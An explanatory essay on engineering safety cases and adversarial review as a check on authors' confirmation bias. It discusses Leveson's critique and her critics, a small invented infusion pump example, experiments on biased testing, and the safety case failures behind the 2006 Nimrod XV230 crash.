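# Adversarial review of safety cases as a remedy for confirmation bias

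## What is a safety case, and what is an adversarial review of one?

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write them for railways, nuclear plants, offshore platforms, military aircraft and medical devices, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the practice to the most capable AI models. "Assurance case" is a broader term that also covers properties such as security. In an adversarial argument review, someone is assigned to find reasons why the argument in a safety case fails. Such reviews are one proposed response to a criticism, made most forcefully by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will gather support for that conclusion when they should be looking for hazards.

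Under the older style of regulation, a regulator wrote detailed construction codes and a company claimed safety by meeting them. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, attributes the shift away from this style to accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash. Both industries had safety standards, but the designers and operators had not shown that they had thought about safety systematically and thoroughly. The new rules therefore require the company itself to explain why its system is safe enough, and somebody else has to find the explanation convincing.

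### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the brakes work in the wet". Evidence is what the author offers in support, including test results, analyses, inspection records and experience from service. The argument is the chain of claims that leads from the evidence to the main claim. A case needs both argument and evidence. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of real cases, notes that a company can have a document called "the Safety Case" without having a safety case. He complains of documents with hundreds of pages of failure tables and almost no explanation of how the tables relate to safety, which leaves the reader to guess at the reasoning.

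Nobody can show absolute safety, so the case has to set the level of risk that counts as "acceptably" safe. It also has to specify the intended use as part of the "given setting", because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong use (Kelly's example is a house brick).

The author is the person or team that writes the case, and usually works for the developer or operator. A regulator, or sometimes a customer, decides whether to accept it. Often an independent assessor also judges whether the case is adequate. Independence comes in degrees. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) requires only that the reviewers took no part in developing the case, so they can work for the same company. Unlike an assessor, who can simply report that the case is sound, a challenger has to argue against it.

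According to *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments*, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that medical device companies accompany an assurance case with a separate "confidence argument" that gives the reasons to trust the main argument and its evidence.

### Where the hazards come from

Before anyone can argue that a system is safe, somebody has to work out how it could hurt people, a process called hazard analysis. Engineers go through the design systematically, list the conditions that could lead to harm, estimate how severe and how likely each harm would be, and record the results in a hazard log. For each hazard in the log, the person writing the safety case then claims that the design has reduced the risk enough, and cites evidence.

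So a hazard missing from the log is also missing from the case. Hawkins gives the example of an insulin pump whose log lists three hazards: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. The author writes a claim for each. Experience with earlier pumps then reveals a fourth hazard, allergic reactions to the pump's materials. The case looks complete, but it has no claim about this hazard because the log has no entry for it.

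### A small example

The pump case below is invented, and far smaller than any real one. A home infusion pump pushes a drug, such as a strong painkiller, through a tube into a patient's vein over many hours, with no nurse present. "Free flow" means that the tube comes loose from the pump mechanism and gravity empties the bag into the patient.

- Main claim: the pump does not deliver a harmful overdose in home use.
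  - Subclaim 1: free flow is prevented.
    - Evidence: a bench test in which a safety clamp closed every time a technician pulled the tube out of the pump.
  - Subclaim 2: the software limits the dose.
    - Evidence: a test log in which the measured flow never rose above the set maximum, whatever rate the tester keyed in.
  - Subclaim 3: the alarm is heard in time.
    - Evidence: a listening test, held in a quiet room, in which every volunteer heard the alarm within ten seconds.

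The third subclaim is a backstop. If the clamp or the software fails, someone can still stop the pump by hand, provided they know something is wrong.

The argument also assumes, without listing it as a claim, that the three subclaims together are enough. They may not be. If the tube kinks, pressure builds up behind the kink, and a patient who straightens the tube can receive the stored drug in one surge. This could happen even if the clamp, the software limit and the alarm all worked as claimed.

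Practitioners usually draw a structure like this as a diagram, most often in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. Claims go in rectangles, references to evidence in circles, and explanations of the reasoning in parallelograms. Arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it. The current version, in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), added a dashed arrow for a challenge and a cross for any element that a challenge has defeated. A diagram makes an argument easier to follow and therefore easier to attack, though, as the standard points out, it does not make the argument true.

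### Confirmation bias, advocacy and honest mistakes

Confirmation bias is people's tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour a belief they already hold or a conclusion they have set out to reach. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson, in *Confirmation Bias* (1998), calls it "unwitting selectivity" in how people acquire and use evidence. It is unwitting, unlike deliberate advocacy such as debating, where the speaker and her audience both know that she is presenting one side.

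An honest mistake differs from bias because no preference produced it. If the pump case's author misreads a column in the test log, the error is as likely to make the pump look worse as better. Bias pushes errors in one direction. A biased author runs the alarm test in a quiet room, gets a pass and moves on. If the test had failed, the same author would have checked the sound meter, questioned the volunteers' hearing and run it again. Each of those steps is reasonable on its own, but the author takes them only when the result is unwelcome.

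Nickerson concedes that deliberate selectivity is hard to distinguish from unwitting selectivity, and popular usage often ignores the distinction. A 2016 World Economic Forum article, for example, calls intentionally compiling one-sided evidence a "motivated" form of confirmation bias. For safety cases, the narrower sense, which covers only unwitting selectivity, is more useful because deliberate omission, simple error and bias need different remedies. A duty of disclosure might make an advocate reveal that she ran the alarm test in a noisy kitchen, saw it fail and left it out of the case. A careful checker with no hostile intent can catch a misread column. The biased author has nothing to disclose, because it never occurred to her to run the test in a kitchen. Someone else has to look for evidence that does not exist yet, and the argument for appointing an opponent is that an opponent has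 a reason to look.

### Three kinds of defeater

A challenger produces a list of defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of an argument. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) sorts defeaters by the part they attack.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. One against the claim "free flow is prevented" might be a service report that the clamp on a pump of the same model cracked and let the bag run empty.

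An undermining defeater is a reason to think the evidence is unsound. For example, the flow meter used in the dose-limit test may have been out of calibration. The software limit may still work, but the test log is no longer grounds for believing that it does.

An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence itself is correct. "The alarm test used a quiet room" is one example. The volunteers heard the alarm, but that doesn't show that a tired relative will hear it from another room with the television on. The kinked tube is also an undercutting defeater, but it applies to the higher step from the subclaims to the main claim, because all three subclaims can be true while the main claim is false.

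The vocabulary is not fully settled. Hawkins uses two categories, rebuttal and undercutting. The Safety-Critical Systems Club uses both words in different senses in different parts of its standard, and promises in a footnote to fix this in the next version. Goodenough's three categories have the advantage of helping the author identify whether the claim, the evidence or the inference needs repair.

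### Attacking the argument and testing the pump

A challenger can raise the quiet-room objection from the test report alone, and be right, without knowing whether people at home can hear the alarm. To find that out, somebody has to take the pump to a noisy home, put the patient behind a closed door and set the alarm off. This test may show that the pump was fine or that the hazard was there all along, but the objection is valid in both cases because the argument was weak.

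*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in more technical terms. Fault tree analysis identifies events that can contribute to a hazard, and failure-mode analysis evaluates the consequences of failures, whereas defeaters target weaknesses in the assurance argument. The distinction is not strict. A reviewer who knows the field can bring in facts from outside the document, such as an incident with a competitor's pump, and Hawkins regards this as one of the main benefits of independent review. A good objection can also prompt a test, depending on how the safety case's author responds.

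Goodenough lists the possible answers to counterevidence, and they fit the alarm problem. The author can fix the system, with a louder alarm or a pager for the carer. The author can restrict the claim to homes where a carer stays within earshot. The author can dispute the objection, for instance by using the alarm's measured loudness to argue that it would be heard over household noise. Or the author can accept the doubt and record the lower confidence. Any of these may satisfy a reviewer who wants the comment closed, but only a fix changes the pump. A restriction can also reduce risk if people obey it, but a sentence in a user manual is weak protection in a home with no nurse.

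This is how a review can succeed as a review and leave the hazard in place. Hawkins's insulin pump, meant as an illustration of good practice, shows how easily it could happen. His author raises five challenges:

| Challenge | Answer |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | An argument about how engineers write and check the document |
| Users may modify the pump | Rebutted, citing tests that show the pump is tamper-proof |
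| Users may not follow the guide | Training, and audits of how people use the pump |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | An argument about how the team compiled it, and a scheme for users to report new hazards |
| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions | A new entry in the log and a new claim, with the evidence still to come |

Some of these answers would improve conditions around the pump, and the reporting scheme might well catch a problem, but none of them changes the device. This is a teaching example, so it doesn't show how often real teams redesign. Hawkins does list changes to the system among the permitted answers, but an author could follow the method faithfully to the end of the example without anyone changing the hardware. Worse, Gohar and colleagues worry that where teams keep poor records of how they found and resolved defeaters, a company can game the audit and project unearned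 confidence.

Some evidence points the other way. Kelly retells an insider's account of a plant at Sellafield, the British nuclear site, where the designers developed a firm proposal before the safety department saw it. The department found significant hazards and could not make a convincing case, so the designers started again. Their second proposal had other serious problems. Only the third, which had safety among its design requirements from the start, was acceptable. The demand for a convincing argument clearly changed what got built, at great expense. But the first proposal failed because of hazards in the design, found by people who then had to write the case themselves. The story doesn't test adversarial review, because no challenger had attacked a finished document.

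Requiring an adversarial review might change what authors look for and what gets built, or it might change only what the document says. In principle, one could find out by comparing projects that must face a challenger with similar projects that need not. If the requirement changes what authors look for, their hazard logs and test plans should contain items that no reviewer asked for, such as an alarm test in a noisy kitchen. If it changes what gets built, there should be design changes, such as a louder alarm. If it changes only the wording of subclaim 3, the patient is no safer.

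## Why might writing a safety case bias its author?

Leveson, an MIT professor who has worked on several major accident investigations, began studying safety cases after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster, while advising the presidential commission on the spill. Many people were suggesting that the United States copy Britain, where the operator of an offshore rig has to produce a safety case for the regulator. She read everything she could find on the subject and came out against the idea. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses "safety case" more narrowly than many engineers do, to mean only an argument for why a system is safe.

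Her criticism contains three distinct claims that are easy to confuse. She thinks that authors who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret what they find accordingly. She also thinks that regulators who start from the author's argument come to see the system as the author does, and that industries which regulate safety in other ways have better safety records. One of her sharpest critics comes close to accepting the claim about authors while rejecting the other two.

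### What the goal does to the author

Leveson argues in the lecture slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that people focus on evidence, and interpret it, in ways that confirm the goal they have set themselves. Even an honest author whose goal is to prove that a system is safe will therefore concentrate on evidence that it is. The author can always find some such evidence, and some way to argue for safety, whether or not the system is safe.

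The infusion pump shows how this might happen. The author needs evidence for the subclaim that the alarm is heard in time, so she looks for a test that could supply it. A listening test in a quiet room is cheap, easy to repeat and likely to pass. Nobody lists the homes where the alarm would go unheard, because the argument doesn't need such a list.

Writing a safety case can also bias how its author interprets evidence. Suppose that one volunteer had taken forty seconds to react because he was looking at his phone. An author who wants to show that the alarm works will be tempted to discard him as a bad subject. Someone looking for hazards would see him as a realistic example, because many carers are distracted.

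Writing a safety case can also affect when its author stops looking for problems. Leveson's slides don't spell this out, but it follows from her premise, and it may do the most damage. An author arguing that a pump is safe has a natural point to stop, when every claim has evidence. After that, another alarm test can only weaken the argument or leave it roughly unchanged. An engineer looking for ways the pump could kill a patient has no such stopping point, so she continues until she runs out of time, money or ideas.

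In early 2014 these views set off a long quarrel on the System Safety mailing list, during a discussion of a New York Times opinion piece by the chair of the US Chemical Safety Board. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, objected to the term "confirmation bias". Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reserves it for a loop in which a person believes something, acts as if it were true, experiences the world as if it were true, and ends up believing it more. His example is the local vicar, who is often late for the Sunday service and races to church on a bicycle, crossing a street with little traffic but few drivers who keep to the speed limit. No car has ever been in his way, so he keeps doing it. Ladkin argues that if a system really is safe, then experiencing it as safe is what everyone wanted, and it is hard to accuse people of bias when they have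 reached the truth.

He takes Leveson to be describing a reader who faces hundreds of pages, can't follow half of the mathematics, and accepts the conclusion more or less on faith. He agrees that this deserves a name but wants a different one.

Ladkin's definition is much narrower than Nickerson's, which covers how people seek and interpret evidence as well as how firmly they end up believing. Ladkin's appeal to the truth is also weaker than it looks, because he concedes most of the point by making an exception for people who are right by luck. An author who never checked whether the pump's alarm is audible in a noisy kitchen may be right that it is, but only by luck, and nobody could tell that from the outcome. Changing the word would not affect Leveson's claim about authors.

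### Hazard analysis as the replacement

Leveson would stop certifying systems on the basis of an argument that they are safe. She would rely instead on hazard analysis, in which engineers look for ways the system can be unsafe, and would have them use the results to shape the design from the beginning. An analyst who finds twenty ways for a pump to harm a patient has done the job well, whereas the same list makes it harder for a safety case author to argue that the pump is safe.

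Her own method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst first maps who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller receives. The analyst then identifies what the system must never do and looks for scenarios that would make it do so, including scenarios in which nothing breaks. The kinked tube is a good example of such a scenario. The motor turns as the software commands, but if no sensor measures the flow that reaches the patient, the software gets no signal that the drug is collecting behind the kink. Every component meets its specification, so an engineer who only asks which part might fail could easily miss the hazard.

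The slides report two results that favour STPA. Analysts used it to look for ways an American ballistic missile defence system could launch by accident, and found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, all the components were operating exactly as intended, and the cause was a case the software did not cover or an obscure timing problem. MIT and the Japanese space agency also compared STPA with fault tree analysis on an unmanned cargo craft that supplies the International Space Station. STPA revealed causes of trouble that the fault trees had not.

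These results are good reasons to take STPA seriously, although Leveson is reporting on her own method. They are much weaker evidence about safety cases, because neither study included a team that was writing one. The cargo craft study compared two methods of looking for hazards, so a difference in goal can't explain the difference in results. The missile study was a "non-advocate" assessment, according to the slides, so the assessors' lack of a stake in the answer may explain some of its success.

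The author of a safety case can also use STPA to fill the hazard log. Tracy White, an engineer who uses safety cases to deal with a regulator, was perturbed by the suggestion that a safety case might omit a claim to have done rigorous hazard analysis. The suggestion came up in the thread where Leveson (2014) summarised her position, in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*.

Another reply is that every certification regime must end in a judgement that the system is safe enough, as when someone clears an aircraft to fly. Peter Wilkinson, who worked on offshore safety regulation in Britain and Australia, makes a version of this point in his review of Leveson's working paper of the same title. He says prescriptive rules amount to a promise that whoever follows them will be safe. The Safety of Work podcast episode *Are safety cases an impending crisis?* extends the point to hazard analysis, since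 people who try to identify and control hazards are implicitly claiming to make the system safer. Leveson grants in her abstract that certification usually depends on whether a product reduces the risk of specific losses to an acceptable level.

This is correct, so any workable version of her remedy must let someone eventually conclude that a system is safe. But her complaint is about what engineers do before anyone reaches that conclusion. The fact that a jury has to deliver a verdict doesn't mean the detective should start with one. Matthew Squair (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, distinguishes between reporting "this is what we found and this is what we did" and arguing "the system is safe because X". A regulator could reach a decision from either document. Squair had wavered on safety cases before eventually deciding against them.

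Leveson overstates the contrast when she claims, in another message, that following a required process "is not subject to confirmation bias" because it doesn't require anyone to select information for the regulator or disregard negative evidence. She was answering Les Chambers, who had written the safety case for an environmental control system on an underground railway. Chambers agreed with her about the bias but thought it was prevalent under every kind of regulation. In all of them, a developer makes statements to a regulator and supplies evidence, which can be selective. A team can run a compulsory test and produce polished paperwork without learning much about the product.

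Chambers has the stronger argument here. Hazard analysis gives engineers a better question to work on, but they will still prefer a particular answer. An engineer who follows STPA step by step still decides which scenarios are credible, how far to pursue each one and when the list is complete. The same goes for MIL-STD-882, the US military's system safety standard, which Leveson contrasts with safety cases because it requires developers to follow specific procedures. According to Leveson's slides, the standard specifies what to do but not how, and its tasks may or may not be required on a given project. That gives a team that wants to finish on time a lot of discretion.

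### Do regulators take over the author's view?

Leveson doubts that reviewers will catch the hazards an author misses, because she expects them to share the bias of the people who wrote the argument. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher then at the University of York, restated her position more exactly on the mailing list. In Rae's reading, she is suggesting that an explicit argument leads the regulator into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator should be playing an adversarial role (Rae, 2014, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*).

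In the pump example, a reviewer who starts from the diagram will check the clamp, then the dose limit, then the alarm, and may find all three fine. But the diagram doesn't mention kinks, so nothing in it would make the reviewer think of one. Leveson's doubt about regulators therefore also applies to adversarial review, since a challenger starts from the same diagram and could miss the same problem.

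Rae disagrees with her. He thinks regulators who check compliance with prescriptive rules already have this problem on a huge scale, and that an explicit argument is more likely to reduce it. In a later message he adds that where a standard leaves engineers some freedom, writing an argument may force them to choose sensibly and justify the choice. A written justification also gives a reviewer something definite to disagree with. Rae calls this an open empirical question and doesn't claim to have settled it.

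Rae also concedes that when people see an unfamiliar notation, they lose focus and examine the argument's detail less closely. He was uncomfortable that the public could find hardly any good examples of GSN, the usual notation for safety cases, but plenty of horror stories about it.

Ladkin's more basic objection is that assessors in civil aviation and under safety-case regimes both deal with documents full of arguments and evidence, and probably with a couple of the people who wrote them, so any effect on an assessor's thinking should be the same in both settings. He says he knows companies that present the same case for the same equipment in aviation certification and in safety-case proceedings. He also reports that he works closely with six to twelve professional assessors and sees no systematic bias in them, and that his students assess arguments well once they have learned how.

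The impressions of colleagues and students are weak evidence. A colleague who shares an assessor's blind spots would struggle to notice them, and students doing a logic exercise have no customer waiting for a product. The identical documents are harder to dismiss. If a company sends the same file to two regulators, the name of the regime can't explain why one of them would be taken in by it. But this shows only that the bias may be equally strong in both places, and it could be serious in both.

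Ladkin also asked why aviation's designated engineering representatives, specialists whom the Federal Aviation Administration authorises to check compliance data on its behalf, don't suffer from confirmation bias "in spades". Tom Ferrell, who worked in aviation certification, replied in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Ferrell, 2014) that different representatives and government specialists look at most of the data, in effect checking each other's work. At least one of them is supposed to be free of pressure from the project's budget and schedule, and they ask a lot of what-if questions. The arrangement fails when there is political pressure, or when reviewers check the format of the data and neglect its technical content, which Ferrell was seeing more and more. He expected no difference if safety cases became the norm.

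On this account, the protection depends on who the reviewers are and what they ask, so it would work just as well or as badly on a safety case. Wilkinson makes a similar argument about offshore oil. He accepts that Leveson's points about confirmation bias are important, and says they are why the British and Australian regimes put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the regulator. But he helped develop both regimes, so he is not neutral, and his review gives no example of a challenge that exposed a hazard.

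Challenging a safety case also takes people. Leveson reports that Norway's petroleum safety authority had about 100 staff on compliance and audit work for 105 offshore installations, all with postgraduate training or the equivalent. Britain had about as many inspectors as rigs, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. She also recalls a European regulator who told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand, so they accepted the applicants' probability calculations. When she asked how they could know whether the calculations were even reasonable, he had no answer.

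That regulator knew too little to succeed even if he had no bias, and a challenger who knew as little would fail too. Rae thinks regulator competence is a huge problem with or without safety cases, and points to Buncefield, the English fuel depot that exploded in 2005. He says nobody had properly reviewed its safety report because the regulator lacked the resources.

Nobody in this exchange had evidence that an explicit argument makes regulators more or less critical. Leveson and Rae each propose a plausible mechanism, but the two mechanisms would have opposite effects.

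### SUBSAFE and the accident statistics

Leveson's favourite example of a regime that works without safety cases is SUBSAFE, which the US Navy set up after the nuclear submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. The programme covers the parts of a submarine that keep water out and those that let the vessel surface if water gets in. The Navy certifies each submarine using records of inspections, measurements and tests that others can verify. In testimony on offshore drilling, published by MIT, Leveson told legislators that the nuclear Navy had lost a submarine every two to three years before 1963, and that the United States had lost none in the 48 years since.

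Neither half of Leveson's sentence is quite right. USS Scorpion sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard, though the Navy had not yet certified it under SUBSAFE, so the loss doesn't count against the programme's own record. Thresher was the first nuclear submarine that the Navy lost, so the earlier losses must have been older, conventionally powered boats, and some of the improvement may be due to better submarines.

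Even so, SUBSAFE has an impressive record, and it shows that an organisation can run a dangerous technology well without asking anyone to write an argument that it is safe. It is less clear whether others could copy it. Wilkinson points out that a single organisation runs the submarine fleet, which has only a few classes of vessel. Offshore oil has many companies and many kinds of installation, and even platforms that look alike are typically unique in design and equipment. He thinks detailed rules are possible for submarines because the fleet has so little variety.

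Leveson's working paper also made the much bolder claim that some industries that had adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replies that she gives no source for this and that the published figures for the North Sea don't support it. His figures don't prove much either, because they begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime did, and so don't allow a before-and-after comparison.

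The two of them agree that hardly anyone has studied the question rigorously. Major accidents are rare, and the effect of safety cases is difficult to separate from everything else that changes at the same time. When a member of the mailing list mentioned Britain's good safety record and its safety-case regime together, Leveson answered that Britain had been ahead for at least a century before safety cases existed, and that tying accident rates to ways of regulating was "dicey at best". This is a good argument, but it applies equally to her own use of civil aviation and submarines.

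The comparison with aviation also depends on how one defines a safety case. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, defines it as any joined-up set of documents that purports to show that a system is adequately safe. By that definition aircraft makers write safety cases all the time, though by Leveson's they write none. In his exchange with Rae, Ladkin called the aircraft makers' safety cases pretty good in general but poor on avionics software. He also pointed out that English law specifies what a safety case for an offshore installation or a railway must contain, which makes those documents prescriptive as well. Wilkinson adds that Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, had recommended using safety-case and prescriptive rules together. Most of the world's dangerous industries would therefore be hard to classify as either "safety case" or "prescriptive"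 when comparing accident records.

Wilkinson wishes Leveson had quoted more from a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's safety case regulations improved the identification and control of hazards. Some organisations had never thought about their operations in such a structured way until they wrote a safety case. This is evidence against Leveson's claim about authors, because it suggests that writing a safety case can make people see more hazards. However, the review dealt with perceived benefits, and a company that had never thought systematically about its hazards would probably have gained from any exercise that made it do so.

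### The evidence that authors are biased

Most discussions of confirmation bias go back to an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960 in *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*. Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They tried to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule once they felt confident of it.

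The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". A typical student guessed something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two", and tried 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Wason said yes each time, and the student became more confident of a wrong answer. Trying 1, 2, 10 would have exposed the mistake, because the student would have expected a no and heard a yes. Only six students were right the first time they announced a rule. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced a rule.

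Wason's students only loosely resemble an author who runs only the tests she expects to pass. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha explained why in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987). The students' tests could not expose their error because the true rule was broader than their guess. When a guess is too broad, testing cases that ought to fit it works well. The safety claim for an unsafe system is usually too broad. For example, a test in an ordinary noisy home would refute the claim "The alarm is heard in time in every home", even though that home ought to fit it. The pump's author would go wrong only if she preferred the easy cases among those the claim covers, and Wason didn't measure that preference. His students also weren't working for an employer or trying to get anything approved.

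Software testing is closer to engineering practice. A tester can check that a program does what its specification describes, or feed it inputs and situations that the specification doesn't provide for. In experiments published in 1994, Laura Leventhal, Barbee Teasley and Diane Rohlman found that testers favoured the first kind of test. More expertise and more complete specifications only partly reduced this tendency. In *A Controlled Experiment on Time Pressure and Confirmation Bias in Functional Software Testing* (2019), Iflaah Salman, Burak Turhan and Sira Vegas asked 42 graduate students to design tests from a written specification. The students wrote significantly more tests that agreed with the specification than tests that went against it. The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen this preference, but it had no statistically significant effect.

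Some of this imbalance isn't due to bias, since a specification mostly describes what should happen and so leads testers to write more tests of that kind. The larger problem for Leveson's argument is that nobody had asked these testers to show that anything was safe. Their job was to find faults, and they still favoured confirming tests. This supports her belief that engineers have the bias, but it also suggests that her hazard analysts would have it, and it can't show that writing a safety case makes it worse.

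The abstract of Chris Hobbs's *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) states that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. It then introduces an experiment on whether the notation used for an argument influences the argument's structure. The abstract gives no design, number of participants or result, so it can't serve as evidence here. The experiment also addresses a different question, because notation could change an argument's structure without making the argument any less one-sided.

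Notation matters to some practitioners. In the white paper *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, the software company BlackBerry QNX describes preparing the same argument twice. It wrote one version in GSN because external auditors expect that format. To convince its own safety engineers, it also prepared a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that attaches probabilities to claims and so leaves room for doubt.

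People who work with safety cases are divided, sometimes within the same study. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) invited 45 people and interviewed the nine who agreed, including developers, safety analysts, academics and two assessors from a US federal agency. Some of the nine worried that safety cases are too flexible, because manufacturers write their own arguments and may overlook or omit something. The researchers describe this as a risk of confirmation bias or conflict of interest, but don't separate these two different problems. In a follow-up survey, the participants rated this concern sixth in importance among seven challenges. Difficulty navigating a large safety case came first.

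Three of the nine thought that writing a safety case made a team think more rigorously about safety. One analyst said that documenting an argument forces the author to notice an assumption and ask whether there is any evidence for it. This is Rae's mechanism, reported from experience. Accounts from nine volunteers can't show how often this happens, and people are poor judges of their own bias. But their accounts fit with Leveson's if the effect depends on the author's situation. An author has more to lose by noticing a bad assumption when the pump is already in production than when the design can still be changed.

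Kelly, who did much to develop GSN, described that second situation in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), a short article in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's newsletter. He complained of the "apologetic safety case", which avoids uncomfortable truths about a finished system so that the developers don't have to face a redesign. Other safety cases played down shortcomings, for example by claiming that the team had dealt with every hazard when it hadn't quite. He also thought that a safety case needs one person with the skill to write it and another with the skill to challenge it, and that the challenger was too often missing. His criticism is more persuasive than an opponent's would be, because he wanted the method to succeed. But he was drawing on his own experience and didn't count good and bad cases. Some of what he describes also sounds deliberate, and so would not be confirmation bias.

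Other proponents have since accepted some of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) dismiss some objections to safety cases because they rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. The official inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which Leveson cites often, reached similar conclusions about a single, very bad safety case.

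Leveson's claim about authors therefore has moderate support. The experiments make it very likely that engineers share the general preference for confirming tests, and people on both sides of the argument report seeing one-sided safety cases. Her further claim that arguing for safety makes this preference worse is plausible but rests on experience and inference. There is no direct evidence for or against the claim about regulators. The claim that other regimes do better has the least support, since the accident figures can't isolate the effect of a safety case and Leveson herself distrusts such comparisons. A fairly simple experiment, which none of the studies described here ran, would help test the claim about authors. Researchers would give two groups of engineers the same flawed pump, ask one group to argue that it is safe and the other to find out how it could hurt someone, and count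 the hazards each group reports.

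## What did the reviewers of the Nimrod safety case miss?

Both sides of the argument over safety cases cite the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force flew for some forty years. On 2 September 2006, one Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and exploded. All 14 people on board died. The fleet's safety case had been completed about eighteen months earlier.

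Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced by the training firm Parallel Project Training in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Yet a Ministry of Defence team and an independent adviser had both signed off the manufacturer's work on it.

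### The fire

Fuel got into a compartment in the lower fuselage and touched a duct carrying air at about 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the compartment, which had no automatic fire suppression. The danger had built up in three steps. The manufacturers fitted the original hot-air duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979, and added permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989.

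Investigators had to cut short their examination of the crash site because enemy forces were nearby, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so they worked from photographs and recovered recording equipment. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling. He considered a leaking coupling the next most likely source, and damage from a failed hot-air duct a remote third possibility. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", in a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

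BAE may be right about where the fuel came from. But the same hot-air system ignites it in all three explanations, and Haddon-Cave had no doubt about the ignition source. An adequate safety case had to deal with the duct whichever explanation is correct.

### How the case was written

Safety cases became compulsory for British military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the report quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

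BAE, the original manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, so it was looking for faults in its own design. The ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the aircraft in service, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss took no part. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to a nuclear industry conference, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that very few of them knew the safety case existed.

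Those involved believed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave thought this belief fatally undermined the work by turning it into a form-filling exercise.

Thirty years of flying is real evidence of safety and was reasonable to use, but three facts undercut it. First, the aircraft had changed during those years. When work on the safety case began, the fleet had flown with both the extended hot-air system and the permanent refuelling equipment for only about twelve years. Second, the RAF had started to use its Nimrods much more heavily in the late 1990s, when they were already old. Third, there had been fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that people came to treat as normal. A challenger could have seen the weakness in this evidence from the dates of the modifications.

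BAE drew up a list of hazards and then had to assess each one, classify the risk, and close the entry once there was enough evidence that the risk was under control. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. Some were both open and unclassified, including Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct.

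Unlike the allergic reactions in Hawkins's insulin pump example, the hazard that ignited the fuel was in the log, but nobody assessed it properly.

The project team had to decide what to do about the risks that BAE left over. It classified H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought was plainly wrong. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the team, admitted at the inquest that the hazard assessment contained a mistake. He said they would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if they had known in 2004 what they knew by the time of the inquest. His evidence appears in a BBC report reposted on the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.

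The team also had a warning in November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, when a duct in the same hot-air system ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave calls this a "wake up call" that should have been heeded.

### What the reviewers read

The project team was BAE's customer and also wrote the last phase. It was supposed to understand BAE's work well enough to judge it, follow its own safety management plan, and appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case. Haddon-Cave found that the team had given the job to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision. The team did not read BAE's reports carefully or otherwise check the work, and it never properly appointed the adviser.

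QinetiQ should have checked that BAE had classified the risks appropriately and that BAE's reports included evidence that the risks were under control. It signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports, contrary to the relevant regulations and standards. It also sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and asked no intelligent questions at the meetings that mattered.

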